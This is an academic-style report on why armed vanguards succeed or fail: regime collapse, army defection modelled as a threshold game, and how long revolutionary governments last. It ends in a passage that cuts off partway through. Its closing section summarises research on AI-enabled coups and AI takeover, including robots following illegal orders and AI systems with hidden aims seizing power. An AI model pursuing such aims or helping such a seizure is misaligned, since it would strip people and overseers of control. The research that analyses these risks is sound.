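Outside control loosened in all five successes and in none of the eight attempts, however he treats the partial factors. This condition resembles the loss of a patron but is much broader, because it also covers world wars, economic depressions and mixed messages from a foreign government. A researcher looking back at almost any victory could therefore find an event that fits.

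Some of Foran's coding is also open to dispute. He counts Cuba as having an economic downturn in 1958, although in November of that year the CIA thought the economy was doing well. He also leaves out the Khmer Rouge because he defines a revolution as involving mass participation, so his results are a better guide to broad uprisings than to small vanguards.

Another problem for both him and Wickham-Crowley is that their cases influenced one another. Wickham-Crowley's later article, *Two "Waves" of Guerrilla-Movement Organizing in Latin America, 1956–1990* (2013), finds that Castro's victory inspired imitators across the region within a year. If ten groups fail after copying the same flawed plan, they provide less evidence than if each had tried a different one.

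### Which combinations won?

The same method applies to the twelve cases in the table. Six conditions that are either present or absent make 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations. If "partly" counts as present, the twelve cases cover only eight. Nobody can tell from these cases what would happen under the other 56.

Vanguards won in Russia in October 1917 and Uganda in 1986 but lost in Petrograd in July 1917 and Berlin in 1919, even though all four cases had the same combination of conditions. Each had a war, an elite split, a disintegrating army and a wide coalition. No government lost a patron, and the rebels had little outside help.

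How far the army had disintegrated helps explain the difference. By October 1917 the Russian government could no longer get effective help from the front, and the coup in Uganda had split the national army. In Russia in July 1917 and in Berlin, only some of the troops were unreliable, and the government could still bring in others.

The remaining five winners all fought governments that had lost some or all of a patron's support. None of the five losing groups had this advantage, and Finland's government gained a patron when Germany sent troops to help it. In four of the five winning cases (Cuba, Cambodia, Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria), the army was weakened but had not broken up before the final offensive.

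This suggests that a group with a wide coalition can win in two situations, both of which leave the government without people who will fight for it. In one, the army has already broken up and the government cannot replace it. In the other, the army is weak but intact, and the foreign state supporting it withdraws.

The pattern is only a hypothesis, because it comes from the same twelve cases it explains. The loss of a patron can also mean several things. Najibullah, for example, stayed in power after Soviet troops left but fell after Soviet funding ended.

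### Is weakness visible only afterwards?

One objection to the table is that weakness is easy to find once a government has fallen. Foran accepts that almost all the revolutions he studied surprised analysts, and he warns that theories about "imbalances" in society can become tautologies. James Davies, a theorist of revolution, joked that calling a society dysfunctional was about as helpful as telling a mechanic that an engine was dysfunctional.

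The best reply is evidence from before the government fell. Most of the seven victories have some.

| Case | Warning sign | Time before the capital fell |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, October 1917 | Regiments ignored their commander's order to return to barracks | Six months |
| Cuba, 1959 | The United States suspended arms shipments | Nine months |
| Cambodia, 1975 | American analysts predicted that the government would only just survive the dry season | 16 months |
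| Uganda, 1986 | Officers overthrew the president in the middle of a war | Six months |
| Afghanistan, 1996 | Rival commanders ran most of the country | About four years |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | An analyst concluded that the Taliban would have a slight military advantage without American forces | Seven months |

Syria is the weakest case on this test. Assad's army had been losing men for years, but the accounts that most emphasize its poor condition were written after he fell. The front lines had hardly moved since 2020, so an observer in October 2024 could reasonably have expected the stalemate to continue.

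The most useful warning signs are those that do not depend on the rebels' progress, such as unpaid wages or a patron's announcement that it will leave. A government's loss of territory is also a warning, but it partly measures the outcome the researcher is trying to predict.

Even good signs are of little help in predicting when a government will fall. American intelligence agencies expected Batista to last longer than he did, and most observers expected Lon Nol's army to collapse much sooner than it did.

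The larger gap is that none of these studies counts false alarms, the many governments that pay their soldiers late or quarrel with their generals and survive. A fair test would be to list every government that showed a given warning sign in a given year, then record how many fell to armed rebels within two years. The people judging the signs would need to work only from documents written at the time, without knowing which governments had survived.

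## Why do armies stop fighting for a government?

Most of the winning vanguards began with far fewer fighters than the armies they faced. They won because soldiers surrendered, deserted or stood aside, often in quick succession. Few vanguards destroyed the opposing army in battle. The most likely explanation is that soldiers look at what other soldiers are doing when they decide whether to fight. A garrison that would fight alongside nine others may give up if it expects to fight alone, so a small force can sometimes defeat a large army by beating or winning over only part of it.

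### Can rebels defeat a loyal army?

The main thesis of Chorley's *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943), according to a review in The Spectator, *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), is that the political position of the armed forces generally determines whether a revolution succeeds. The book has chapters on defeat in war, soldiers' own grievances, and fraternisation between troops and crowds. Russell's *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force* (1974) compares fifteen countries, with most attention to Cuba, where Castro had won, and South Africa, where the white-minority government was still in power.

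Barany (2013), in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, sums up a common conclusion that a revolution will fail if the army stays intact and the government uses it effectively. Lenin thought that part of the old army had to help the revolutionaries, but Barany thinks the army's neutrality can be enough. His view fits October 1917 better, since most of the Petrograd garrison took no part in the fighting.

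The condition that the government must use its army effectively is important. In 2021, the Afghan government had spread its troops too thinly to supply them. But the condition also makes the claim harder to disprove, since a historian can say after any defeat that the government used its army badly. A fair test would rate an army's loyalty by what its units did before anyone knew who would win. It would record how many units refused orders, how early they refused, and whether they changed sides or only stayed in barracks.

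### Why each garrison watches the others

Imagine a commander deciding whether to keep fighting. If the government survives, he will be better off having stayed loyal, because he will keep his post and avoid punishment. Call this advantage A. If the government falls, he will be better off having given up in time. Call this advantage B. He does best to give up when

(chance that the government falls) × B > (chance that it survives) × A

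which is the same as saying that the chance of its falling is greater than A/(A + B). If A is 6 and B is 2, he should give up once he thinks the government has more than a 75% chance of falling.

That chance depends largely on what the other garrisons do, so each commander tries to guess what the others will do while they try to guess what he will do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Every garrison may be privately willing to give up but still fight because it expects the rest to fight.

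Military coups are the best-studied example of armies abandoning a government. Singh's *Seizing Power* uses data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the book compares three ways of thinking about a coup. If a coup is like a battle, the stronger side should win, and if it is like an election, the more popular side should. If it is a coordination game, the side that officers expect other officers to join wins.

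The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that those expectations matter so much because officers can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. A review in War on the Rocks says the plotters' best move is to persuade waverers that the outcome is already settled. Batista's officers did much the same in 1952, seizing the Havana barracks before contacting the provincial garrisons.

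Singh's argument also depends on common knowledge, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* points out. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A radio broadcast can create common knowledge, unlike a rumour that each officer hears alone.

Coups are an imperfect guide to guerrilla wars, since coup plotters already belong to the army and usually need only hours or days to seize power. Plotters with strong support also find it easier to look like winners, so even if those who look like winners tend to win, their appearance may not be why they win.

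### An example with ten garrisons

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) gives the simplest model of decisions that depend on what others do. A person's threshold is the number or share of other people who must act before he does. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to an army.

Suppose a government has ten garrisons. The first will defect even if no other garrison has, the second will defect after one other has, the third after two, and so on up to the tenth, which will defect only after all nine others. Once the first defects, the second does too, then the third, and the defections continue until all ten have defected.

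If the second garrison's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first garrison still defects, but the other nine stay loyal because none of them will follow a single defector. The table shows how much the outcome depends on which garrison's threshold changes.

| Change | Thresholds | Garrisons that defect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Second garrison: 1 to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
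| Sixth garrison: 5 to 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| Tenth garrison: 9 to 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |

In the second row, the rebels only need to capture the second garrison by force. With two garrisons gone, the third defects and the other seven follow. A small force can therefore defeat an army too large for it to destroy. The government can use the same logic, because one reliable garrison in the right place may keep the other eight from defecting.

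The average threshold is a poor guide to the outcome, since it is 4.5 in the first row and 4.6 in each of the others. *Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) contrasts a crowd whose members are all keen to act but wait for someone else to begin with a less eager crowd that contains a full chain of thresholds. Only the second crowd acts. Similarly, ten garrisons with a threshold of 1 each will all stay loyal, although they are on average much readier to defect than the ten in the first row.

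Granovetter's equation covers any set of thresholds. Let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by step t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are no higher than x. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is 12, the equation gives about four rioters. If it is 13, practically all 100 people riot. Nobody watching the crowd beforehand could see so small a difference.

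### Why collapses take people by surprise

Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) argues that people who dislike their government keep quiet as long as the opposition looks weak. The rewards of publicly supporting a side grow as that side grows, and each person weighs them against the discomfort of hiding what they think. A government that most people privately hate can therefore look secure until a minor event shows them how many others feel the same way.

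The fall of the tsar in February 1917 is one of Kuran's examples. Most observers believed that the army was loyal to Nicholas II and that no revolution could succeed without its support. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious". Even Lenin, speaking in Switzerland at the start of 1917, did not expect his generation to see the revolution.

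In Kuran's model, a shift in expectations can bring down some governments but not others. In one of his examples, the opposition's support shrinks to nothing if people expect it to be below 20%, but grows to 100% if they expect it to be higher. In another, people want change so little that no shift in expectations could start a revolution. An analyst may therefore be able to tell that an army is fragile but not when it will collapse. The CIA was roughly in this position in Cuba in late 1958.

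The model also implies that a group's behavior can be a poor guide to its members' views. Granovetter describes two nearly identical crowds, one that riots and one that watches a single man break a window. He writes that newspapers would call the first crowd radicals and the second solid citizens. Likewise, an army that dissolved in ten days may have been only slightly less loyal than one that survived.

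Lustick and Miodownik, in *When do institutions suddenly collapse*, started from the premise that such chain reactions can happen but rarely do. They used computer simulations of interacting individuals to test Kuran's ideas and look for conditions that make these chain reactions more or less likely.

Applying these models to civil wars raises several problems:

- Kuran limits his analysis to sudden revolutions and sets aside governments that fall after long civil wars, although he thinks a refined version could cover them. By 1958 everyone in Cuba knew that Batista had armed opponents. What remained hidden was how much longer his soldiers would fight.
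- In Granovetter's simple version, nobody who has joined can leave. In Petrograd in July 1917, regiments that had stayed neutral went back to the government once they heard that loyal troops were coming.
- Nobody can observe a threshold directly, so it is easy to invent a set of thresholds that fits any outcome.

Garrisons that surrender in quick succession may be copying one another, or they may share a problem, such as running out of ammunition after the same aircraft stopped flying. To tell which, a researcher would need to know when each garrison heard about the other surrenders, and whether those that heard late held out longer than others with similar supplies. A former Afghan official's account of soldiers running because they thought the police had made a deal is good evidence of copying, but only at one set of posts.

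### What makes soldiers readier to give up?

The commander's calculation shows how different kinds of bad news work. Some change his threshold, and others change his estimate of the government's chances.

Missed pay lowers A, because staying loyal is worth less to him. If A falls from 6 to 4, his threshold drops from 75% to 67%. Safe surrender terms raise B. If B then rises from 2 to 4, the threshold drops further, to 50%. He will give up once the government seems to have only an even chance of winning, even if he likes the rebels no better than before.

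Fear of being sent to the front also makes soldiers less willing to fight for a government. For a soldier in Petrograd in 1917, the government's survival could mean a return to the trenches. Distrust of commanders has a similar effect, since a soldier who thinks his officers are stealing his rations or plotting against him has less reason to expect them to reward his loyalty or send help.

Lost battles and a patron's departure mainly change commanders' estimates of who will win. They are especially dangerous to a government because they affect many garrisons at once. When a patron publicly announces that it is leaving, every commander hears the news and knows the others have too.

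Kuran argues that a change in what people privately want can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one by itself, while a change in the rewards for supporting each side can do both. This suggests that unpaid wages and generous surrender terms are better warning signs that an army will stop fighting than soldiers' dislike of the president.

Barany puts most weight on the army's internal cohesion. A united army will probably act as one, whether it supports the government or not. Armies can divide over ethnicity, religion, rank, branch of service, and the better pay and equipment that rulers often give to elite units. Elite units are usually more loyal than the rest, but Ethiopia's Imperial Guard, which Emperor Haile Selassie had built up to be personally loyal to him, tried to overthrow him in 1960. In Tunisia in January 2011, according to the history website Brewminate (2026),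 the mutiny that brought down President Zine el Abidine Ben Ali began in an elite police unit guarding the Interior Ministry. It spread to other security forces as protesters marched on the presidential palace, and he fled within hours.

He also expects conscripts to be more sympathetic to a popular uprising than professional soldiers, because they come from the whole population. He lists seven uprisings since 2000 that succeeded against conscript armies, including those in Serbia, Georgia and Egypt, and four that failed against professional ones, in Burma, Zimbabwe, Iran and Bahrain. However, Iran also has compulsory military service, and most of these uprisings were largely unarmed. Afghanistan's army collapsed in 2021 even though it consisted of volunteers.

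Whether an army keeps fighting depends on its generals as well as its soldiers. Barany suggests that generals whose civilian rulers have always supervised them closely may be unable to act decisively in a crisis. This could help explain why Assad's commanders neither organised an effective defence in 2024 nor removed him.

### What studies of desertion have found

McLauchlin's *Desertion* (2020) compares military units in the Spanish Civil War, using statistics and qualitative evidence. According to a summary by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, McLauchlin finds that soldiers judge one another's willingness to fight mainly by actions that someone who did not intend to fight would be unlikely to take. They also rely on social ties and group membership, but suspecting men on the basis of stereotypes can backfire.

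According to the book, threatening soldiers who have already tried to desert can deter others, but threatening soldiers who have not tried is more likely to make them desert. A government that treats its troops as likely deserters may therefore increase desertion.

The book chapter *Trust, Mistrust, and Desertion in Civil Wars* describes how many units stay together because each soldier will fight if the others do. This is a threshold too. Once enough soldiers doubt that the rest will fight, the same rule gives each of them a reason to leave. The chapter also describes soldiers who feign enthusiasm while looking for a chance to desert, much like the citizens in Kuran's model. This makes trust harder to build, because a commander cannot easily tell which soldiers are sincere.

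The largest set of desertion data here concerns rebels. *Why Rebels Stop Fighting* analyses more than 19,000 reported deserters from the FARC, a left-wing guerrilla army in Colombia, between 2002 and 2017. It combines data from Colombia's defence ministry with detailed reports of interviews with deserters, and finds that desertion rose because the organisation was in decline. An armed group keeps its members through rewards, shared beliefs and the threat of punishment. As the group declines, all three weaken, and members act more on their own wishes.

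These results come from a guerrilla army fighting a stronger state, so the numbers do not apply to government troops. The same mechanism plausibly affects them, though, and Lon Nol's badly paid and underfed army in Cambodia is a likely example. A small vanguard that stops winning can also fall apart in this way.

Desertion does not always bring down a government. *Why Rebels Stop Fighting* notes that Syria's armed forces found suitable replacements for the troops they lost during the civil war, much as the German government had found other troops in Berlin in 1919.

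### Does rebel violence keep soldiers loyal?

Stephan and Chenoweth compared armed and nonviolent campaigns, 267 in all, and found no statistically significant difference in the defections they caused. Their argument that soldiers are afraid to surrender to armed rebels implies that armed campaigns should cause fewer.

As predicted, the estimated odds of major defections were higher for nonviolent campaigns than for armed ones, by a factor of about 1.5. But given the standard error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.6, so the test neither confirms the argument nor rules it out.

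Defections appear to have helped nonviolent campaigns much more than armed ones. They multiplied the estimated odds of success relative to failure by about 46 in nonviolent campaigns and by about 2 in armed campaigns, where the effect was not statistically significant. The pooled estimate, in which defections more than quadrupled the chances of success, does not show this difference. The exact figures deserve little weight, partly because the nonviolent estimate rests on only 94 campaigns and the published table gives impossible negative values for some of these ratios.

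Stephan and Chenoweth also report major defections in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful armed ones. The armed figure is good evidence that armed movements can reach some goals without breaking an army, but weaker evidence that they can take a capital that way. It is therefore a less serious problem for Chorley and Russell than it seems to be, even though about two-thirds of armed winners had no major defections. The armed campaigns include wars against foreign occupiers, who can go home with their armies intact. The researchers also counted only large-scale defections, so a series of besieged garrisons that surrendered one at a time might not qualify.

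The individual cases suggest that violence can make surrender more frightening for soldiers, as Stephan and Chenoweth argue, but can also make loyalty more dangerous. When guerrillas cut the only road to an outpost, its soldiers have a practical reason to disobey, rather than the moral reasons that a crowd of unarmed protesters gives them. Major Quevedo's surrender to Castro and the Taliban's deals with Afghan outposts both followed sieges.

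Violence can also change what people believe about the government. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, models a vanguard that uses violence to convince the public that opposition is widespread. The model has two possible outcomes. In one, a revolution may happen, and social and economic conditions affect how many people are likely to join. In the other, a revolution certainly does not happen. The argument concerns civilians, but a successful attack could have a similar effect on soldiers who are unsure how strong the rebels are.

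Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the rebels treat prisoners. A promise of safety, like the one Syria's rebels made, works only if soldiers believe that every rebel unit will keep it. Stephan and Chenoweth observe that violent movements sometimes limit whom they attack, but that this takes a high degree of control over the campaign. A disciplined vanguard is more likely to have that control than a loose alliance of militias, so its discipline may help it most after the shooting stops, when frightened soldiers decide whether to come out.

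## Did the winners keep power?

Five of the seven winning groups took power long enough ago to judge, and three of them kept it for decades. The Bolsheviks' state lasted until 1991. In 2022, Castro's was still standing, more than sixty years after his victory, and Museveni was still president of Uganda. The Khmer Rouge and the first Taliban government each fell to a foreign invasion within about five years. The Taliban's return in 2021 and the fall of Assad in 2024 are too recent to judge.

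Taking a capital gave these groups less power than it seemed to. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, point out that the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the major cities in October 1917. They quote the writer George Pettee, who compared victorious revolutionaries to "fearful children, exploring an empty house, not sure that it is empty". Forty sailors occupied Petrograd's State Bank in a morning, but its staff refused to release money to the new government for about three weeks.

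### How often does the old regime return?

*Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* (2023), by the political scientist Killian Clarke, covers 123 revolutions between 1900 and 2015 in which large numbers of ordinary people, armed or unarmed, helped overthrow a government. Clarke looked for counterrevolutions, which he defines as attempts to restore a version of the old regime by coup, invasion, rebellion or uprising. He counted only attempts that came within ten years and that former officials led or joined.

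He found 98 attempts, spread over 65 of the revolutions. Twenty-two succeeded, so the old regime came back after 18% of revolutions.

Clarke measured a revolution's violence by the number of people killed, by whether it involved a civil war of at least two months, and by whether the new government had its own army, militia or guerrilla force. On all three measures, the more violent revolutions were less likely to suffer a reversal. When the old regime tried to return, its chance of success was about 50% after a nonviolent revolution and about 10% after a very violent one. Across all revolutions, including those that faced no such attempt, the chance of a reversal was about 20% after a nonviolent revolution and 8% after a very violent one.

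Violent revolutions were about as likely as nonviolent ones to face an attempted counterrevolution. Clarke suggests that violence may leave the old elite more desperate but with fewer soldiers, and that these effects cancel out.

The simple counts show much the same pattern. Counterrevolutions overthrew 5 of the 63 new governments that had their own armed force (8%) and 17 of the 60 that did not (28%). Clarke concludes that it is "virtually impossible" for the old regime to return after a violent revolution, which is a little strong given that it happened in 5 of 63 cases. Still, foreign armies were decisive in at least two of the violent revolutions that failed to last, in Chechnya and Afghanistan.

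The statistical estimates are less reliable than the counts. Clarke's models of success use 12 explanatory variables but only 62 revolutions, and he acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could have caused both the violence and the survival. But the results held when he changed the control variables and removed the most influential cases.

One of those variables was whether a vanguard party had led the revolution. This gave no clear protection once he accounted for violence. If anything, the estimates are weak evidence of the opposite effect.

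Armed groups are more likely to keep power once they win it, but not by enough to make up for their lower chance of winning. In Chenoweth's data, 26% of armed campaigns and 51% of nonviolent ones succeeded. In Clarke's data, 92% of governments with their own force and 72% of those without one avoided a counterrevolution. Multiplying the two sets of rates gives about 24% for armed campaigns and 37% for nonviolent ones. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different events.

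Clarke has since developed the argument into a book, *Return of Tyranny* (2025). In a 2025 interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, *Killian Clarke Warns Counterrevolution is a Threat to Nascent Democracies*, he says that counterrevolutions reverse about 30% of democratic revolutions but fewer than 10% of leftist or ethnonationalist ones. He explains briefly that the democrats "don't have guns". But some democratic revolutions have survived because their leaders called supporters back into the streets. Venezuela's new leaders defeated an attempted military coup this way in 1958, when they called out hundreds of thousands of people, according to *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions*, a report on one of Clarke's seminars by the Stanford research centre CDDRL.

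### Two revolutions in Cuba

Clarke compares Castro's victory with an earlier Cuban revolution to show why a new government needs its own army. In July 1933 a bus drivers' strike grew into a general strike against the dictator Gerardo Machado, who fled in August. Batista, then a sergeant, led a revolt of junior officers and took control of the army. These officers and radical students made Ramón Grau, a university professor, president.

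Grau's government had no armed force of its own. When moderate opponents rebelled in November, it had to rely on Batista's army, which was still essentially Machado's with new senior officers. Antonio Guiteras, one of the government's radicals, began building a rival force that month, but too late. In January 1934, after the government had lasted about a hundred days, Batista told Grau to resign. Guiteras tried to launch a general strike to save the government, but failed.

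Castro had only a few thousand fighters in January 1959, but they were loyal to him and Batista's army had fallen apart. He jailed its senior officers, absorbed rival rebel groups into his own forces and put former guerrillas in charge of many state institutions. Batista's army had numbered about 30,000. Castro's peaked at 300,000 in the early 1960s, or about 4% of the population, while military spending rose from 2.3% of GDP to 7.6%.

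This army defeated at least three counterrevolutions. In August 1959 the government captured a planeload of fighters armed by the Dominican Republic. Rebels in the Escambray Mountains held out for several years, but the army had defeated them by the mid-1960s. In April 1961, 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and equipped by the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs and lost within 72 hours.

Clarke argues that Soviet protection does not explain these early victories, because Castro's alliance with Moscow mostly took shape after the Bay of Pigs. This is persuasive, but the United States also chose not to send its own army. The comparison therefore shows that a loyal army can defeat exiles and local rebels. It is much weaker evidence of how Castro would have fared against an American invasion.

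### Can enemies make a government stronger?

To study why some dictatorships last for decades, Levitsky and Way searched a list of 355 dictatorships since 1900 and another list of leaders who had held power for less than a year. They found 20 governments that came out of a violent social revolution. In such a revolution, outsiders overthrow a government by force, the old state collapses, and the new rulers try to remake society. The 20 include the revolutionary governments of Russia, Cuba and Cambodia, and the one that took power in Afghanistan in 1996. Uganda is not among them because Museveni did not attempt such radical change.

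Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) found in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* that dictatorships founded in social revolution are especially durable. In Levitsky and Way's summary, 71% lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other dictatorships. The dates in their list give 71% only if the revolutionary governments of Finland and Hungary, which fell within months, are left out. Including them would lower the figure to about 64%. The figure for other dictatorships probably leaves out very short-lived governments too, so a large gap would remain if both figures included them.

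Levitsky and Way's explanation starts with the recklessness of many revolutionaries, who seize property, attack powerful institutions and threaten other countries, and whose enemies then fight back. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. In Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way argues that leaders such as Lenin and Mao ended up creating very strong institutions by making these enemies.

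A government that survives such a war tends to come out of it with three advantages:

- **A cohesive elite.** Leaders who fear for the revolution's survival treat defection as treason. Trotsky despised Stalin, but he pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even after it had excluded him.
- **A strong and loyal army.** The new rulers build the army themselves and fill its senior ranks with people from their own movement. Soldiers overthrew only two of the 20 governments, in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau.
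- **Weakened rivals.** War gives the government a reason and the means to destroy other parties, landowners and independent organisations that could lead an opposition.

Some revolutionary governments avoided a major war by compromising with their opponents. Levitsky and Way argue that these governments were safer at first but less stable later, because they never built the same institutions as governments that fought such wars.

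This theory is hard to disprove because a government that survives a war counts as strengthened by it, while one that loses counts as an "early death". Groups that were already united may also be better at surviving wars, in which case the theory would wrongly attribute their earlier strength to the wars. Levitsky and Way reply that social revolutions happen in weak or collapsed states, which should make a new government less durable. But a very cohesive movement can take over a weak state, so this only partly answers the objection.

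A 2023 review of *Revolution and Dictatorship*, the book that sets out the theory, raises another problem. Only six of the 20 governments fully developed all three advantages. Five of those were communist, and many scholars would also call the sixth, Angola, communist. Most of Eastern Europe's communist governments developed all three too, although the book does not class them as revolutionary. Communist methods of rule may therefore explain part of what Levitsky and Way attribute to violent revolution.

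### How the Bolsheviks won the civil war

Germany had the most dangerous army near Petrograd after October 1917. In March 1918 the Bolsheviks made peace by giving up Ukraine, the Baltic provinces and other territory. The Left SRs, who had joined the government a few months earlier, quit in protest. Germany's defeat that November removed the threat.

By then the Bolsheviks were fighting the Whites, a loose alliance of armies led mainly by former tsarist officers. The Whites attacked from Siberia, the south and the north-west, and Britain, France, Japan and the United States sent troops to support them.

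The sailors and Red Guards who had taken Petrograd were far too few to fight the civil war. The Red Army began as a volunteer force in early 1918, but the government brought back conscription within months. By the end of 1920 the army had about five million men on its rolls, more than 150 times the number Trotsky thought had taken part in the final operations of October 1917. Only a minority fought at the front, and desertion was very common.

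The party had far too few trained officers for an army of this size. Trotsky, now in charge of the war effort, recruited and then conscripted tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers, over the objections of many Bolsheviks. Political commissars had to countersign these officers' orders, much as the Military Revolutionary Committee had demanded the right to approve Kerensky's orders. The government also threatened to punish the families of officers who changed sides.

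Geography also helped the Bolsheviks, who held Moscow, Petrograd, the centre of the railway network and most of the arms factories, so they could move troops between fronts while the White armies struggled to coordinate. Many peasants hated the Bolsheviks for seizing their grain but were more afraid that the Whites would bring back the landowners. The foreign powers were tired of war and never sent enough troops to decide the outcome.

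Levitsky and Way note that the civil war also allowed the Bolsheviks to destroy the Mensheviks and the SRs. By 1921 the party had roughly 700,000 members and commanded one of the largest armies in the world, so it was no longer a small armed group. That March, sailors rebelled against one-party rule at Kronstadt, the naval base whose men had helped overthrow Kerensky, and the Red Army crushed them.

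### Three governments that fell early

Hungary's communists, led by Béla Kun, held power for little more than four months. They took office in March 1919 in alliance with the Social Democrats. Unlike the other groups in this report, they did not seize power by force, because the previous government had resigned rather than accept an Allied demand to withdraw from more territory. Kun's government lost support in the countryside by nationalising the large estates instead of dividing them among the peasants. It built an army and tried to spread the revolution abroad, but Romanian troops with Allied backing brought the government down.

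The Khmer Rouge had a much larger army and had already won a five-year war. They emptied the cities, abolished money and caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million people, by most estimates. They also repeatedly attacked Vietnam, which invaded in December 1978 and took Phnom Penh two weeks later.

Levitsky and Way treat Pol Pot's purges as evidence of a cohesive elite, because he killed so many of his own officials without splitting the leadership. But Khmer Rouge officers from eastern Cambodia fled the purges to Vietnam, and some returned with the Vietnamese invasion to form the next government. Clarke's list of successful counterrevolutions omits Cambodia, probably because the new rulers had not belonged to Lon Nol's government, which the Khmer Rouge had overthrown. Clarke's figures therefore understate how often violent revolutionary governments lose power.

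The Taliban's domestic enemies, the Northern Alliance, could not remove them on their own. The Taliban refused to break with al-Qaeda after its attacks on the United States in September 2001. American bombing and the Northern Alliance's advance then brought down the Taliban government within about three months. Some local commanders who had joined the Taliban when they were winning changed sides again.

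Levitsky and Way suggest that regimes are most likely to fall early in small countries exposed to foreign intervention, though they say they have too few cases to be confident. Cuba is an obvious exception, because its regime lasted even though the country is small and very close to the United States.

### What did governing require?

A vanguard can seize a capital when soldiers stand aside, but to govern it needs people who will carry out its orders, often in places where it has few supporters. The Bolsheviks and Castro therefore needed many more soldiers after their victories than before them. But having more soldiers was not enough to keep power, as the Khmer Rouge's defeat shows.

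New rulers also need people who know how to run an army, a railway or a bank. The Bolsheviks employed skilled former enemies and watched them closely. The Khmer Rouge persecuted educated people and had few skilled administrators left, but Vietnam invaded before anyone could see how long their state could last without such people.

The evidence on revenue is similarly limited. According to Levitsky and Way, most revolutionary governments went through severe economic crises, and many survived. They seem to have needed enough food and money to keep their soldiers, even if most other people were poor. The Bolsheviks fed the Red Army by seizing grain from the peasants. They replaced the seizures with a tax in March 1921, when revolts had made seizing grain too dangerous to continue.

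The evidence is strongest on foreign invasion, which ended all three governments that fell early. Avoiding it was partly luck, since Lenin could not have arranged Germany's defeat. But he had also ceded a large part of the old empire to stop the German advance, whereas Pol Pot kept attacking a much stronger neighbour and the Taliban would not give up al-Qaeda.

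## Could similar periods of state weakness open for AI systems?

The vanguards that won all faced governments that had run out of people willing to fight for them. If AI systems took over the work of soldiers and officials, governments could fail in different ways. Several writers have described AI counterparts to war, splits among elites and a collapsing army. No AI system has tried to seize a state, so the evidence is mostly reasoning and historical comparison.

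### Who would be taking power?

Much of the published argument is about AI-enabled coups, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI that obeys them to seize a state. Such a coup would leave a human ruler in charge, unlike an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human institutions against the will of the people in charge of them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is almost entirely about people using AI. It names leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. AI systems act for themselves in only one passage, where plotters who had not noticed that their systems had other aims might win, then lose power to those systems.

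*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies and governments could hand one task after another to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, until people have little influence left, without anyone needing to seize power. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses an AI system taking power for itself.

Forethought assumes future AI that can outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, it said these abilities were far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

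### War and other emergencies

War weakened Russia's government mainly by exhausting its soldiers. Machines do not tire, so the danger with AI is that a government at war might adopt it too hastily.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a worsening dispute with a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him. The army wants the robots quickly, so the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody has planned a coup. Forethought adds that pandemics, natural disasters and political instability could also lead to rushed deployment, under emergency powers and with little oversight.

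Kulveit and colleagues think rivalry between states could have this effect even in peacetime. A country that relied on people for its defence or economic development could fall behind one that gave more of that work to AI.

Governments might also have too little time to make decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, while elections, legislatures and human learning continued at their usual speed. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper also compares the situation to technology advancing normally while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Even a government with a loyal, well-paid army could then respond too late to a challenger.

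These are mainly arguments about mistakes by governments. For an AI system itself to benefit, it would also need an aim that its developers had not intended and that more careful testing would have revealed. Rushed deployment makes such an aim more likely to go undetected, but does not by itself create one.

War could also make governments more careful. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that armed forces have serious security practices and already worry about foreign infiltration. A government at war has more reason to look for sabotage in its weapons. Researchers could assess which effect is stronger by comparing how long armies test autonomous weapons in wartime and peacetime, and how many serious faults later appear in each group.

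### What the conquistadors add

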